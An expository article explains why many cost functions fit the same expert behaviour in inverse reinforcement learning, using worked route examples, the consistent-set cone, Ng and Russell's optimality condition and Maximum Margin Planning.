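# Why many cost functions explain the same expert behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

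## The problem of inferring costs from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the costs an expert was trying to minimise from a record of what the expert did. The expert may be a driver, a pilot, a physician or another program. Control engineers, who studied the problem first, call it inverse optimal control. The main difficulty, known since the 1960s, is that many different cost functions make exactly the same behaviour optimal. A method can therefore find a cost function that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly but differs from the one the expert was trying to minimise.

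### States, costs and a walk across a park

The usual model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a rule for how likely each next state is after a given action in a given state, and a cost function $c(s,a)$, which gives each state and action a number the agent wants to keep low. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Much of the literature uses rewards instead of costs. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so maximising reward is the same as minimising cost.

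Since the agent acts many times, its costs have to be added up over time. The standard total is

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

the expected sum of all costs under the policy, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later costs count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a cost of 10 at the next step counts as 9 now, and a cost of 10 one step later counts as 8.1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a lower total. For a journey that ends at a goal, one can set $\gamma=1$ and simply add.

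For example, in *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009) trained a route planner for an outdoor robot on satellite images. A person had drawn on the images the paths the robot should take between pairs of points. Each patch of ground is a state, and each move to a neighbouring patch is an action. If moves always succeed, the MDP is a graph, and a search method such as Dijkstra's algorithm finds the lowest-cost path through it.

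Nobody wants to set a separate cost for every patch of ground on a satellite map, so engineers describe each step by features, measured properties such as "this is road" or "this is grass", which they collect in a vector $f(s,a)$. A linear cost multiplies the features by a weight vector $w$ and adds up: $c(s,a)=w\cdot f(s,a)$. The cost of a whole path $\xi$ is then

$$C(\xi)=\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} w\cdot f(s,a)=w\cdot F(\xi),\qquad F(\xi)=\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} f(s,a).$$

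The vector $F(\xi)$ holds the feature counts of the path $\xi$, which are the totals of each feature along the path. For a stochastic policy, the feature counts are expected totals, discounted in the same way as the costs. Two paths with equal feature counts have the same cost for any choice of weights.

Suppose a park has a road that loops around a lawn, and a walker has three routes from the gate to the café. A step on the road costs her 1 and a step on grass costs 2, so her weight vector is $(1,2)$.

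| Route | Road steps | Grass steps | Cost with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the road | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cut the corner | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Cross the lawn | 0 | 4 | 8 |

She cuts the corner. An observer with a map can see her route and count the road steps and grass steps, but cannot see the last column.

### Two directions, and two reasons to go backwards

Planning and reinforcement learning ordinarily solve the forward problem of finding the route from the weights, while the inverse problem is to infer the weights from the route. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the typical data as a log of states, actions and next states without rewards, and explains that the problem is called "inverse" because the rewards are missing.

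*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which set out the inverse problem for machine learning, gives two reasons for wanting to solve it. The first is apprenticeship, where the observer wants a machine that acts as skilfully as the expert. The second is to find out what a natural system is optimising. Kang gives examples of both. An engineer who records expert helicopter pilots wants a reward that makes a learning algorithm fly the same way. A labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers wants to know the workers' preferences themselves, and a health economist wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit when they choose a treatment.

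An apprentice could copy the expert's actions directly instead of inferring a cost function. Some early systems did this, such as ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that predicted a steering angle from an image of the road ahead. Ratliff and colleagues object that such a system is short-sighted, because the features of the present moment would have to encode the distant consequences of each action. A predictor that agrees with the expert on nearly every step can still produce a sequence of steps that never reaches the goal. A planner with a learned cost computes the distant consequences itself, and it can do so on a map of terrain the expert has never visited.

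An error in the weights can matter for one purpose and not the other. If the observer concludes that the walker's weights are $(1,\,2.8)$, the three routes cost 6, 5.8 and 11.2, so cutting the corner still has the lowest cost. A robot with these weights would walk through this park exactly as she does. But as an estimate of how much she minds grass, 2.8 is 40 per cent too high.

A small error in the weights can also produce a visibly different route. If her true weights were $(1,\,2.95)$ and the observer settled on $(1,\,3.05)$, the estimate would be only about 3 per cent off, which would be excellent for a study of her preferences. But the robot would stay on the road, because under the estimated weights the corner costs 6.05 and the road costs 6. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the measure. The robot's route differs from hers, but by her own weights it costs 6 and hers costs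 5.95, a difference she would hardly care about.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this last measure, the cost of the learner's behaviour by the expert's own standard. The paper shows that its algorithm comes close to the expert's performance by that measure, even though it may never recover the expert's reward. For linear costs, this follows from the identity above. If the learner's feature counts match the expert's, their total costs match under every weight vector, including the true one, so nobody has to know which one is true. This is a strong result for an apprentice who wants to perform as well as the expert, but it doesn't help an economist who wants to know the expert's actual costs.

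Copying the expert can require more accurate weights in a new setting, though. Suppose the walker is in a second park, where she must choose between five steps of road and two steps of grass. With weights $(1,2)$, the grass route costs 4 and the road 5, so she takes the grass. With $(1,\,2.8)$, the grass costs 5.6, so the robot that copied her perfectly in the first park takes the road. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) makes the general point with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas brought against forecasting models. People's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a pattern fitted to the old behaviour can mislead in the new setting. Predicting what people will do there may require the specific rewards they face, not just some reward that fits the old behaviour. How accurate the weights must be therefore depends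 on how far the new setting is from the original demonstrations, and imitation in the original setting is the easiest case.

### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, started from an optimal policy and a system's constraints and asked which "criterion function or functions" lead to that policy. They found methods for solving some simple cases. A year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem in the form that later writers usually cite, which is to find the set of all performance indices (cost functions, in present terms) for which a given control law is optimal.

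Kalman worked with linear systems and quadratic costs, and the smallest case shows what he was up against. Let $x$ be how far an aircraft is off its course and $u$ the correction the pilot applies, with $\dot{x}=u$. The pilot pays $q x^2$ for being off course and $r u^2$ for effort, added up over all future time. The best control is then proportional to the error, $u=-kx$, with gain

$$k=\sqrt{q/r}.$$

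An observer who measures a gain of 2 learns that $q/r=4$, but cannot determine $q$ and $r$ separately from the gain. For example, $q=4$ and $r=1$ give the same gain as $q=40$ and $r=10$.

Kalman gave a complete analysis for systems with a single control variable. His central theorem states that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, explain in engineering terms that the feedback must reduce the effect of variations in the components. An observer can therefore fail to infer the cost either because no cost function of the chosen kind fits the behaviour or because, when one fits, many others do too.

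Control theorists still face the second difficulty. In the general version of the problem, matrices replace $q$ and $r$, and a further matrix sets the cost of the final state. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, call the problem "trivially ill-posed" as it stands, because multiplying all the matrices by the same positive number leaves the controller unchanged. They note that most studies remove this ambiguity by setting the control cost to the identity matrix. This is a convention, and the observer learns nothing about the expert from it. Scale is not always the only ambiguity. For systems subject to random noise, *Inverse reinforcement learning by expert imitation for the stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control* (2024) includes a theorem that uses a pair of matrix equations to describe a family of state and control weights that can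 differ from the expert's and still produce the same feedback gain.

In their report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler asked which criteria a human operator is optimising if the operator performs optimally. They fitted cost coefficients to published models of human tracking behaviour and called the data inconclusive, with a hint that some trends were consistent with an optimising operator. Their warnings have remained more useful than their estimates. They pointed out that one can define loss functions that make any control system optimal, even an unstable one, and they restricted the admissible systems and costs to exclude such cases. They also recalled a result from the 1950s that, for signals with Gaussian noise, the predictor that minimises the mean squared error also minimises every other error criterion that is symmetric and grows with the size of the error. An observer who saw somebody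 predict in this way could not tell whether that person minded large errors much more than small ones or only slightly more, so the form of the cost function is ambiguous as well as its coefficients.

Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, when they tried to infer utility functions from choices. In machine learning, Stuart Russell raised the problem in 1998, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit him with observing that it is ill-posed (it has no unique answer) even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Two years later Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue in each of their three algorithms. Two of these are for an observer who knows the whole policy, and the third is for one who has only a finite number of recorded trajectories.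 To choose among the rewards that fit, they preferred one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the others. Maximum Margin Planning (MMP), the framework that Ratliff and colleagues built on, also chooses by this kind of separation, or margin.

### The cost function that explains everything

The simplest case of degeneracy is the cost function $c(s,a)=0$ for every state and action. Every policy $\pi$ then has total cost $J_c(\pi)=0$, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. In the park, weights of $(0,0)$ give all three routes zero cost, so the walker's choice is consistent with her having no preference among them.

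If zero is allowed as a cost function, every inverse problem of this kind therefore has a solution, and an algorithm could return zero without using the data. This makes "find a cost function under which the expert is optimal" too weak an instruction. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a plain-language introduction, presents this as the reason Ng and Russell turned the task into an optimisation problem with a preference among solutions.

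A constant cost has the same effect in a process that runs forever. If every step costs $k$, every policy costs $k/(1-\gamma)$ in total. This does not hold for a journey that ends, because longer routes incur the constant cost more times. With weights of $(1,1)$, the road costs 6 and the other two routes cost 4 each, so the walker's choice ties for best with crossing the lawn.

Forbidding zero weights removes only a single point and leaves its neighbours. Weights of $(0.001,\,0.002)$ make cutting the corner strictly the best route, but the differences in cost between routes are tiny and can be made as small as we like by shrinking the weights further. Some cost functions far from zero are also worthless as explanations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch mention rewards that are positive for the observed action in each state and zero for any other. Theequivalent cost function assigns zero to whatever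 the expert did and a positive amount to everything else. The expert's total cost is then zero, the lowest possible, but we learn only that she wanted to do what she did. A cost that depends only on road and grass cannot single out the expert's steps in this way, because every grass step must have the same cost wherever it lies. Features therefore rule out some worthless answers, but they still allow the weights $(0,0)$.

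### What more data can and cannot settle

More observations can reduce the ordinary uncertainty in an inferred quantity, but they don't resolve the difficulty with IRL. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch separate these problems by splitting IRL into two stages, first estimating the expert's policy from the recorded actions and then inferring the reward from that policy.

The first stage is to estimate the expert's action probabilities, which is an ordinary statistical problem. The estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ is the number of times the expert took $a$ in $s$, divided by the number of visits to $s$. If the expert keeps returning to every state, this fraction converges to the true probability. For example, if the walker cuts the corner on 80 per cent of her walks, the standard error of the observed share is 4 percentage points after 100 independent walks and 0.4 after 10,000. This estimation error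 shrinks towards zero as we observe more walks.

If the observer knows the expert's policy exactly in every state, and knows exactly how the world responds to each action, there is no estimation error. The second stage is as hard as before, because the zero cost still makes that policy optimal for an expert who simply minimises total cost, and so do all the other costs that fit. This non-uniqueness comes from the relation between costs and behaviour, so recording more walks would not remove it.

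In practice, the ambiguity comes both from limited data and from the fact that many cost functions fit even the full policy. An observer with a short record has not seen what the expert does in many states, so more cost functions fit the record than fit the full policy. As the observer collects more data, the set of candidates shrinks towards the set that fits the full policy, but no further.

Even a careful experimenter can mistake a stable estimate for the expert's own weights. A method with a fixed rule for choosing among the candidate cost functions may return nearly the same weights from each new batch of demonstrations. This small spread indicates low estimation error, but it doesn't show that the rule picked the expert's weights, since a different rule could give equally stable but quite different ones. Error bars computed from repeated samples therefore cover only estimation error.

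If a walker always takes her lowest-cost route, one trip through the first park gives as much information as a thousand, and both $(1,2)$ and $(1,\,2.8)$ are consistent with it. Those two weight vectors lead to different routes in the second park, so one trip there rules one of them out.

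## Why different weights give the same route

By testing weight vectors two at a time, as with $(1,2)$ and $(1,\,2.8)$, an observer can learn that more than one fits, but not how many others do. On a small map, three inequalities define the full set of weight vectors that fit.

### Four routes and three inequalities

The map has road cells and grass cells, and four routes cross it. The expert is a walker who minds grass more than the walker in the first park did. Her true weights are $(1,5)$, so a road cell costs her 1 and a grass cell 5.

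| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 |

She takes route A. An observer who knows the map and sees her route still has to treat the weights as unknowns, $r$ for road and $g$ for grass. Route A costs $8r$, and it is optimal if no other route costs less:

- Against B, $8r \le 4r+2g$, so $g \ge 2r$.
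- Against C, $8r \le 5g$, so $g \ge 1.6r$.
- Against D, $8r \le 10r$, so $r \ge 0$.

Each inequality comes from an exchange that the walker turned down. Route B would have saved her four road cells for two grass cells, so a grass cell must be at least as bad as two road cells. Route C would have saved eight road cells for five grass cells, which gives a weaker bound of 1.6 road cells. Route D differs from A only by two extra road cells, so her avoiding it shows only that she doesn't enjoy road for its own sake.

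Each weight vector is a point on a plot with $r$ on the horizontal axis and $g$ on the vertical axis. Each inequality limits the points to one side of a straight line through the origin. The inequality from B allows only points on or above the line $g=2r$, and the one from D allows only points on or to the right of the vertical axis. The points that satisfy all the inequalities form a wedge that starts at the origin and has no upper end. One edge runs up the vertical axis and the other runs through $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$ and so on, with an angle of about 27 degrees between them. The line from C touches the wedge only at its tip, so removing C from the map would not change the wedge.

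Route D does more work than one would expect. Without it, the wedge would be nearly 175 degrees wide and would include $(-1,0)$, the weights of someone who likes roads and is indifferent to grass. Such a person would also choose A over B and C, because A has the most road of the three. With D on the map she would have taken D. (An engineer who forbids negative costs gets the same restriction by assumption.)

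Here is what the four routes cost under four weight vectors from the wedge, of which only the second is the truth.

| Weights (road, grass) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 8 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| (1, 5) | 8 | 14 | 25 | 10 |
| (1, 100) | 8 | 204 | 500 | 10 |
| (10, 50) | 80 | 140 | 250 | 100 |

Route A is the cheapest in every row.

### Scale and direction

The last row is the second row multiplied by ten. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number multiplies the cost of every route by that number, so choices among fixed routes cannot reveal the scale of the weights on any map. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to whether an agent counts its reward in dollars or cents. They call this ambiguity representational and argue that it is superficial, because the two functions give identical optimal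 behaviour in every environment and so describe the same incentives. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, since a different experiment might reduce it.

Amin and Singh also treat adding a constant to every state's reward as a change of representation. Like the constant cost discussed earlier, this leaves the best behaviour unchanged only in processes that run forever. If we add 4 to both of the walker's weights, route A costs 40 and route B costs 38, so she would cut across the grass.

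The scale of the weights doesn't affect the route, so an observer can fix it by convention. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) sets the norm of the weight vector to one. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Lee and Terekhov, 2015) requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to one, which would turn the walker's $(1,5)$ into $(1/6,\,5/6)$. Comparing recovered weights with true ones requires putting both on the same scale first, because otherwise the difference will partly reflect the choice of units. On this map, the simplest convention is to set the road weight to 1, so that the grass weight is the number of road cells the walker would cover to avoid one cell of grass.

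The ratio $g/r$ determines the direction of the weight vector, and the ambiguity here is real because vectors such as $(1,3)$, $(1,5)$ and $(1,100)$ describe people with different tastes. If the only way around a single grass cell were a detour of 20 road cells, the first two people would step on the grass and the third would take the detour. A choice of route can therefore narrow the range of possible ratios, but on the four-route map the observer learns only that $g/r$ is 2 or more.

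The observer could have learned more from an expert who preferred route B. Preferring B to A means $g\le 2r$, and preferring it to C means $4r+2g\le 5g$, so $g\ge \tfrac{4}{3}r$. The ratio $g/r$ would then lie between 1.33 and 2, a wedge of only about 10 degrees. Choosing B bounds the ratio from both sides because it means accepting one exchange of road for grass and refusing another. Routes C and D have their own wedges, and the four wedges fill the plane and meet only along their edges.

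### Why the size of a cost does not show

An optimal expert takes the route with the lowest cost, regardless of how much more the other routes cost. As the grass weight rises from 3 to 100, route B goes from costing 2 more than A to costing 196 more, but the walker still takes A. The order of the other routes doesn't affect her choice either. The second-lowest route is B under $(1,\,2.5)$, with a cost of 9, and D under $(1,5)$. She takes A in both cases, so watching her doesn't reveal which route came second.

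The policy can therefore be right even when a weight is very wrong. A robot with a grass weight of 500 overestimates her dislike of grass a hundredfold but still takes route A every time. The estimate can be too high by any factor, but if it falls below 2, which is 40% of the true weight, the robot cuts across the grass by route B.

Brown and Niekum (2018) generalize this point in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like Abbeel and Ng, they measure a learner's loss by the expert's true reward. By their proposition, every weight vector that makes the expert's full policy optimal has zero loss, unless it gives all states the same reward. This holds in the interior of the wedge but can fail on its edges. At $(1,2)$, which lies on an edge, routes A and B both cost 8, and a planner that breaks the tie in favour of B takes a route that costs 14 by the walker's weights.

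Asking the walker to rank all four routes would reveal more of her preference order. She would put D ahead of B, which means $10r\le 4r+2g$ and raises the lower bound on the ratio from 2 to 3. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, tested demonstrations against pairwise comparisons of trajectories on a small problem. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left a smaller set of possible weights, because a single demonstration implies many inequalities. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smaller set, because they can also rank trajectories that the expert would never take. But even a complete ranking of the walker's four routes would still allow any ratio above 3.

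### The consistent set as a cone

For linear costs, the wedge generalises directly. Suppose an observer has recorded expert paths $\xi^E_1,\dots,\xi^E_N$, and let $\Xi_i$ contain all the paths the expert could have taken on occasion $i$. The consistent set holds every weight vector under which each recorded path was optimal:

$$\mathcal{C}=\big\{\,w:\; w\cdot\big(F(\xi^E_i)-F(\xi)\big)\le 0\ \text{ for all } \xi\in\Xi_i \text{ and all } i\,\big\}.$$

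Here $F$ is the vector of feature counts, as before. The definition follows Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, with paths in place of their general decisions. Each inequality defines a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the intersection of these half-spaces. It is a cone, so if it contains $w$, it also contains every positive multiple of $w$. It is also convex, so the average of two consistent weight vectors is consistent. An observer who cannot decide between $(1,3)$ and $(1,100)$ can use $(1,\,51.5)$ and will still predict route A, although the average is no more likely than either to be the expert's true weights.

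Plotting the routes instead of the weights shows why the cone usually has some width. With road cells on the horizontal axis and grass cells on the vertical axis, A is the point $(8,0)$, B is $(4,2)$, and the four routes are the corners of a thin quadrilateral. A weight vector defines a family of parallel lines, each joining points of equal cost, and the optimal route is the point where the lowest-cost line touches the quadrilateral. At a corner, this line can tilt through a range of angles before it touches another point. Each angle corresponds to a different ratio of grass weight to road weight, so a range of ratios gives the same optimal route.

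Chan and colleagues derive this for linear optimisation problems in general. When an observed solution lies at a corner, the cost vectors that make it optimal are the non-negative combinations of the vectors perpendicular to the sides that meet there. At corner A, those vectors are $(1,2)$ for the side towards B and $(0,1)$ for the side towards D, which are the two edges of the wedge. The true weights are $(1,2) + 3(0,1) = (1,5)$.

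An expert's route need not lie at a corner of the quadrilateral. If the map had a route with five road cells and two grass cells, its point would lie inside the quadrilateral, and only the weights $(0,0)$ could make it optimal. A route with six road cells and one grass cell would lie halfway along the side from A to B. It would be optimal only if grass were exactly twice as bad as road, in which case A and B would be equally good. An observer who saw the walker take this route would therefore learn the ratio exactly, but only because the walker was indifferent between the three routes.

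Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every problem with finitely many states and actions falls into one of three cases. In the first, no non-zero reward fits the policy. In the second, some non-zero rewards fit, but all of them leave the policy tied with another. In the third, infinitely many rewards fit, even ignoring scale, and some of them make the policy strictly best. Komanduru and Honorio warn that when the observer has to estimate the effects of actions from data, the slightest error can turn a problem of the second kind into one of the first or third, so no finite amount of data is enough to solve such a problem reliably.

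For stochastic policies, expected feature counts replace the counts of a single path, and the geometry stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex body. The rewards that fit the expert form the normal cone at the expert's point, which is the set of directions in which no other point of the body lies further out.

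### Ng and Russell's condition for one number per state

Road and grass are only two features, so two numbers fix the cost of every cell on the map. Without features, each state can have its own reward, and the unknown is a vector $R$ with one entry for each of the $n$ states. The condition for this tabular case goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper by Ng and Russell. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ if and only if

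$$(P_\pi-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

$P_a$ is an $n\times n$ matrix whose row for state $s$ gives the probability of each next state after action $a$. In $P_\pi$, the row for $s$ gives these probabilities for the action the policy takes in $s$. $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The inequality must hold in every component, one for each state. For costs, the left side must be at most zero instead.

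The derivation is short, and Cevher (2020), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, goes through it in a lecture. Let $V$ be the vector of expected total rewards from each state under the policy. It equals the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, $V=R+\gamma P_\pi V$, so $V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. An agent who takes action $a$ once and then returns to the policy gets $R+\gamma P_aV$. By Bellman's optimality theorem, the policy is optimal exactly when no such single departure improves on it in any state:

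$$R+\gamma P_\pi V\;\ge\; R+\gamma P_aV .$$

The $R$ on each side cancels, and dividing by $\gamma$ leaves the condition above. Checking single departures takes far less work than checking every deterministic policy. With 100 states and four actions, there are 300 inequalities to check but $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, which is a 61-digit number.

The inverse matrix equals $I+\gamma P_\pi+\gamma^2P_\pi^2+\cdots$. Its entry for states $s$ and $s'$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ for an agent who starts in $s$ and follows the policy, with later visits discounted. Ng and Russell's condition therefore compares the future visits after the policy's own action with those after action $a$, weighting each visit by its reward. This is the same as the comparison between routes, with every state as its own feature.

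The smallest case has two places, a road and a lawn. Each minute the walker chooses where to spend the next one, and she always chooses the road. Departing from this once would put her on the lawn for a minute before she returned to the road, so always choosing the road is optimal exactly when $R_{\text{road}}\ge R_{\text{lawn}}$, whatever the discount factor. Equivalently, the lawn must cost at least as much as the road. The (road, lawn) costs $(1,5)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-3,700)$ all satisfy this, and the pairs that do make up half of the plane.

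Even more cost functions can explain the same route when each cell has its own value. On a map of 100 by 100 cells, this tabular version has 10,000 unknowns, while the version with features has two. It also allows changes that two features cannot represent. One is potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state to each step's reward, without changing which policies are optimal.

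### Requiring a unique best route

The zero vector satisfies all of these conditions. An obvious remedy is to require that the expert's path be strictly cheaper than every other:

$$w\cdot F(\xi^E) < w\cdot F(\xi)\quad\text{for every other path } \xi .$$

Zero fails this test, and so do the edges of the cone, because two routes tie there. The test excludes no other weights in the cone. A strict inequality still holds when both sides are multiplied by the same positive number, so weights close to zero, such as $(0.001,\,0.005)$, pass this test just as they would pass a plain ban on zero. Weights close to an edge also pass, so $(1,\,2.000001)$ is allowed even though $(1,2)$ is not.

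Komanduru and Honorio fix this by replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 1". They can do so because if the expert's policy is strictly best by any amount, multiplying the reward by a large enough number makes it best by at least 1. On the four-route map, every other route must now cost at least 1 more than A. Route D then gives $2r\ge 1$ and route B gives $2g-4r\ge 1$, so the lowest point of the permitted region moves from the origin to $(0.5,\,1.5)$. This excludes the vector $(0.001,\,0.005)$, but multiplying it by 500 gives $(0.5,\,2.5)$, which is permitted. Every ratio $g/r$ above 2 is still available at some scale. The choice of 1 only sets that scale, and requiring a gap of 7 would leave the same ratios.

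### What narrows the cone and what leaves it wide

On the four-route map, the observer could badly misjudge the cost of grass because the routes the walker rejected were much worse for her than the one she took. By her true weights, route B costs 6 more than A, so the observer learns little about how much extra road she would walk to avoid grass. If the map also had a shortcut with four road cells and one grass cell, it would cost her 9, against 8 for route A. She would still take A, but she would now have refused to cross one grass cell to save four road cells. The bound would rise from $g\ge 2r$ to $g\ge 4r$, and the wedge would shrink from 27 degrees to 14.

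How close a refused alternative brings the boundary of the cone to the true weights $w^*$ follows from elementary geometry. If $\Delta=F(\xi)-F(\xi^E)$ is the difference in feature counts, then the angle $\theta$ between $w^*$ and the boundary that the alternative imposes satisfies

$$\sin\theta=\frac{w^*\cdot\Delta}{\|w^*\|\,\|\Delta\|}.$$

The numerator is the extra cost of the alternative, and the denominator grows with the difference between the two routes. The angle is about 15 degrees for B and less than 3 for the shortcut. An alternative rules out weights close to the true ones if it is very different from the expert's route but costs nearly the same. Route D costs only 2 more than A, the smallest extra cost of any alternative on the original map, but it contains no grass, so comparing it with A doesn't show what the walker would give up to avoid grass.

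The expert's starting position also affects which alternatives she rejects. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of one grey cell and five white ones, in which the optimal policy goes around the grey cell. A demonstration from one starting cell shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. A single demonstration from the top right corner, where the expert must choose to avoid grey, is consistent with the same set of weights as the entire policy.

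Several writers measure the size of the set of consistent weights. Larian and colleagues use its volume among weight vectors of length at most one, which for the four-route wedge is about 7 per cent of the total. Brown and Niekum point out that such measures can mislead. If an expert demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the two inequalities combine into an equation, and the consistent set becomes flat and has zero volume. With two features, that equation fixes the ratio of the weights, but with ten it leaves nine dimensions of weights undetermined, even though zero volume implies no uncertainty.

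Some weights can't be pinned down, however many alternative routes the map contains. The walker's route has no grass, so raising the grass weight never raises its cost or lowers the cost of another route. The routes she rejected therefore can't set an upper limit on how much she minds grass. We could infer a limit only if she stepped on grass she could have gone around. The same holds for anything an expert avoids completely. A driver who never enters a cycle lane shows that avoiding it is worth the detours he took, but he could take the same route if he minded it a thousand times more.

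A feature may also have no effect on the comparison between routes. If all four routes cross the same bridge once, the bridge adds the same amount to each route's cost, so its weight can be any number. If every grass cell also lies in the shade, only the sum of the two weights affects the cost of a route. Weights of $(1,5,0)$ for road, grass and shade then fit as well as $(1,0,5)$, in which the walker doesn't mind grass but dislikes shade, or $(1,50,-45)$, in which she strongly dislikes grass and likes shade. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave this kind of ambiguity. Telling these three walkers apart would require a map with some sunlit grass.

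## How Maximum Margin Planning picks one cost function

On the four-route map, requiring every other route to cost at least 1 more than the walker's fixes a scale for the weights but still allows any grass-to-road ratio above 2. A planner needs a single cost function, so its designer must add a rule for choosing one. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) proposed a two-part rule in *Maximum Margin Planning*. Each alternative route must cost more than the expert's by a margin that grows with how much the two routes differ. Among the weight vectors that meet all these requirements, the learner takes the shortest. They adapted the idea from structured prediction, a branch of machine learning in which the learner predicts a whole object, such as a path, instead of a single label.

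### The quadratic program

The loss $L(\xi)$ measures how far a path $\xi$ departs from the expert's. It must be non-negative and equal to the sum of the losses at each step. For path planning, the simplest choice is the number of cells $\xi$ visits that the expert did not. On the four-route map, route B leaves the walker's road for two grass cells, so its loss is 2. Route C shares no cell with route A and has a loss of 5. Route D shares six cells with A and has four of its own, so its loss is 4.

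With $N$ demonstrations, Maximum Margin Planning (MMP) solves

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\;\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \beta_i\,\zeta_i^{\,q}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot F(\xi^E_i)\;\le\; w\cdot F(\xi)-L_i(\xi)+\zeta_i\quad\text{for all }\xi\in\Xi_i\text{ and all }i.$$

The norm $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{r^2+g^2}$ on our map, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on it. The slack $\zeta_i$ is the amount by which demonstration $i$ may miss its margins. All the alternatives to one demonstration share the same slack. The exponent $q$ is 1 or 2, and $\beta_i$ keeps long demonstrations from counting more than short ones. In their experiments, Ratliff and colleagues used squared slack and chose $\beta_i$ to normalise for path length.

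The 2006 paper uses rewards, so its constraints add the loss to each alternative's reward. Reversing the sign of $w$ turns this into subtracting the loss from the cost, as above. Either way, the expert's path must be better than each alternative by at least that alternative's loss.

A real map has far too many paths for a program to list one constraint for each. But if the constraint holds for the path with the lowest value of $w\cdot F(\xi)-L_i(\xi)$, it holds for all of them. One can therefore replace the whole list with a set of variables $v_i(s)$, one for each state, that stand for the lowest remaining cost from that state after subtracting losses:

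$$w\cdot F(\xi_i^E)\le v_i(s_0)+\zeta_i,\qquad v_i(s)\le w\cdot f(s,a)-\ell_i(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s').$$

Here $\ell_i(s,a)$ is the loss of a single step, $s_0$ is the start state, and $v_i$ is zero at the goal. The number of constraints now grows only linearly with the number of state-action pairs and demonstrations, so a standard quadratic programming solver can handle small problems directly.

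### The four-route map solved by hand

With no slack, the three margin constraints for road weight $r$ and grass weight $g$ are:

- Against B, $8r\le 4r+2g-2$, so $g\ge 2r+1$.
- Against C, $8r\le 5g-5$, so $g\ge 1.6r+1$.
- Against D, $8r\le 10r-4$, so $r\ge 2$.

The road weight must be at least 2, which means the grass weight must be at least 5. The vector $(2,5)$ has both weights at their minimum, so it is the shortest vector allowed.

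| Route | Required margin | Cost with (2, 5) | Margin obtained | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 16 | – | 8 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 2 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 25 | 9 | 25 |
| D | 4 | 20 | 4 | 10 |

MMP finds the right route but underestimates how strongly the walker avoids grass. She would cover five road cells to avoid one grass cell, but the learned weights make a grass cell equivalent to only two and a half road cells. They also rank B second, whereas her second choice would be D. The error would change the chosen route on a map with the shortcut mentioned earlier, which has four road cells and one grass cell. The walker would stay on A, but a robot using the learned weights would take the shortcut because its cost is 13, against 16 for A.

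### Why the norm does the choosing

The loss-scaled margins, like the fixed margin of 1, exclude $(0,0)$ and the edges of the cone but no direction in its interior. For linear problems, *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves that a cost vector lies in the interior exactly when the observed decision is the only optimal one. Scaling up any such vector far enough therefore makes it meet the margins, whatever the size of the losses.

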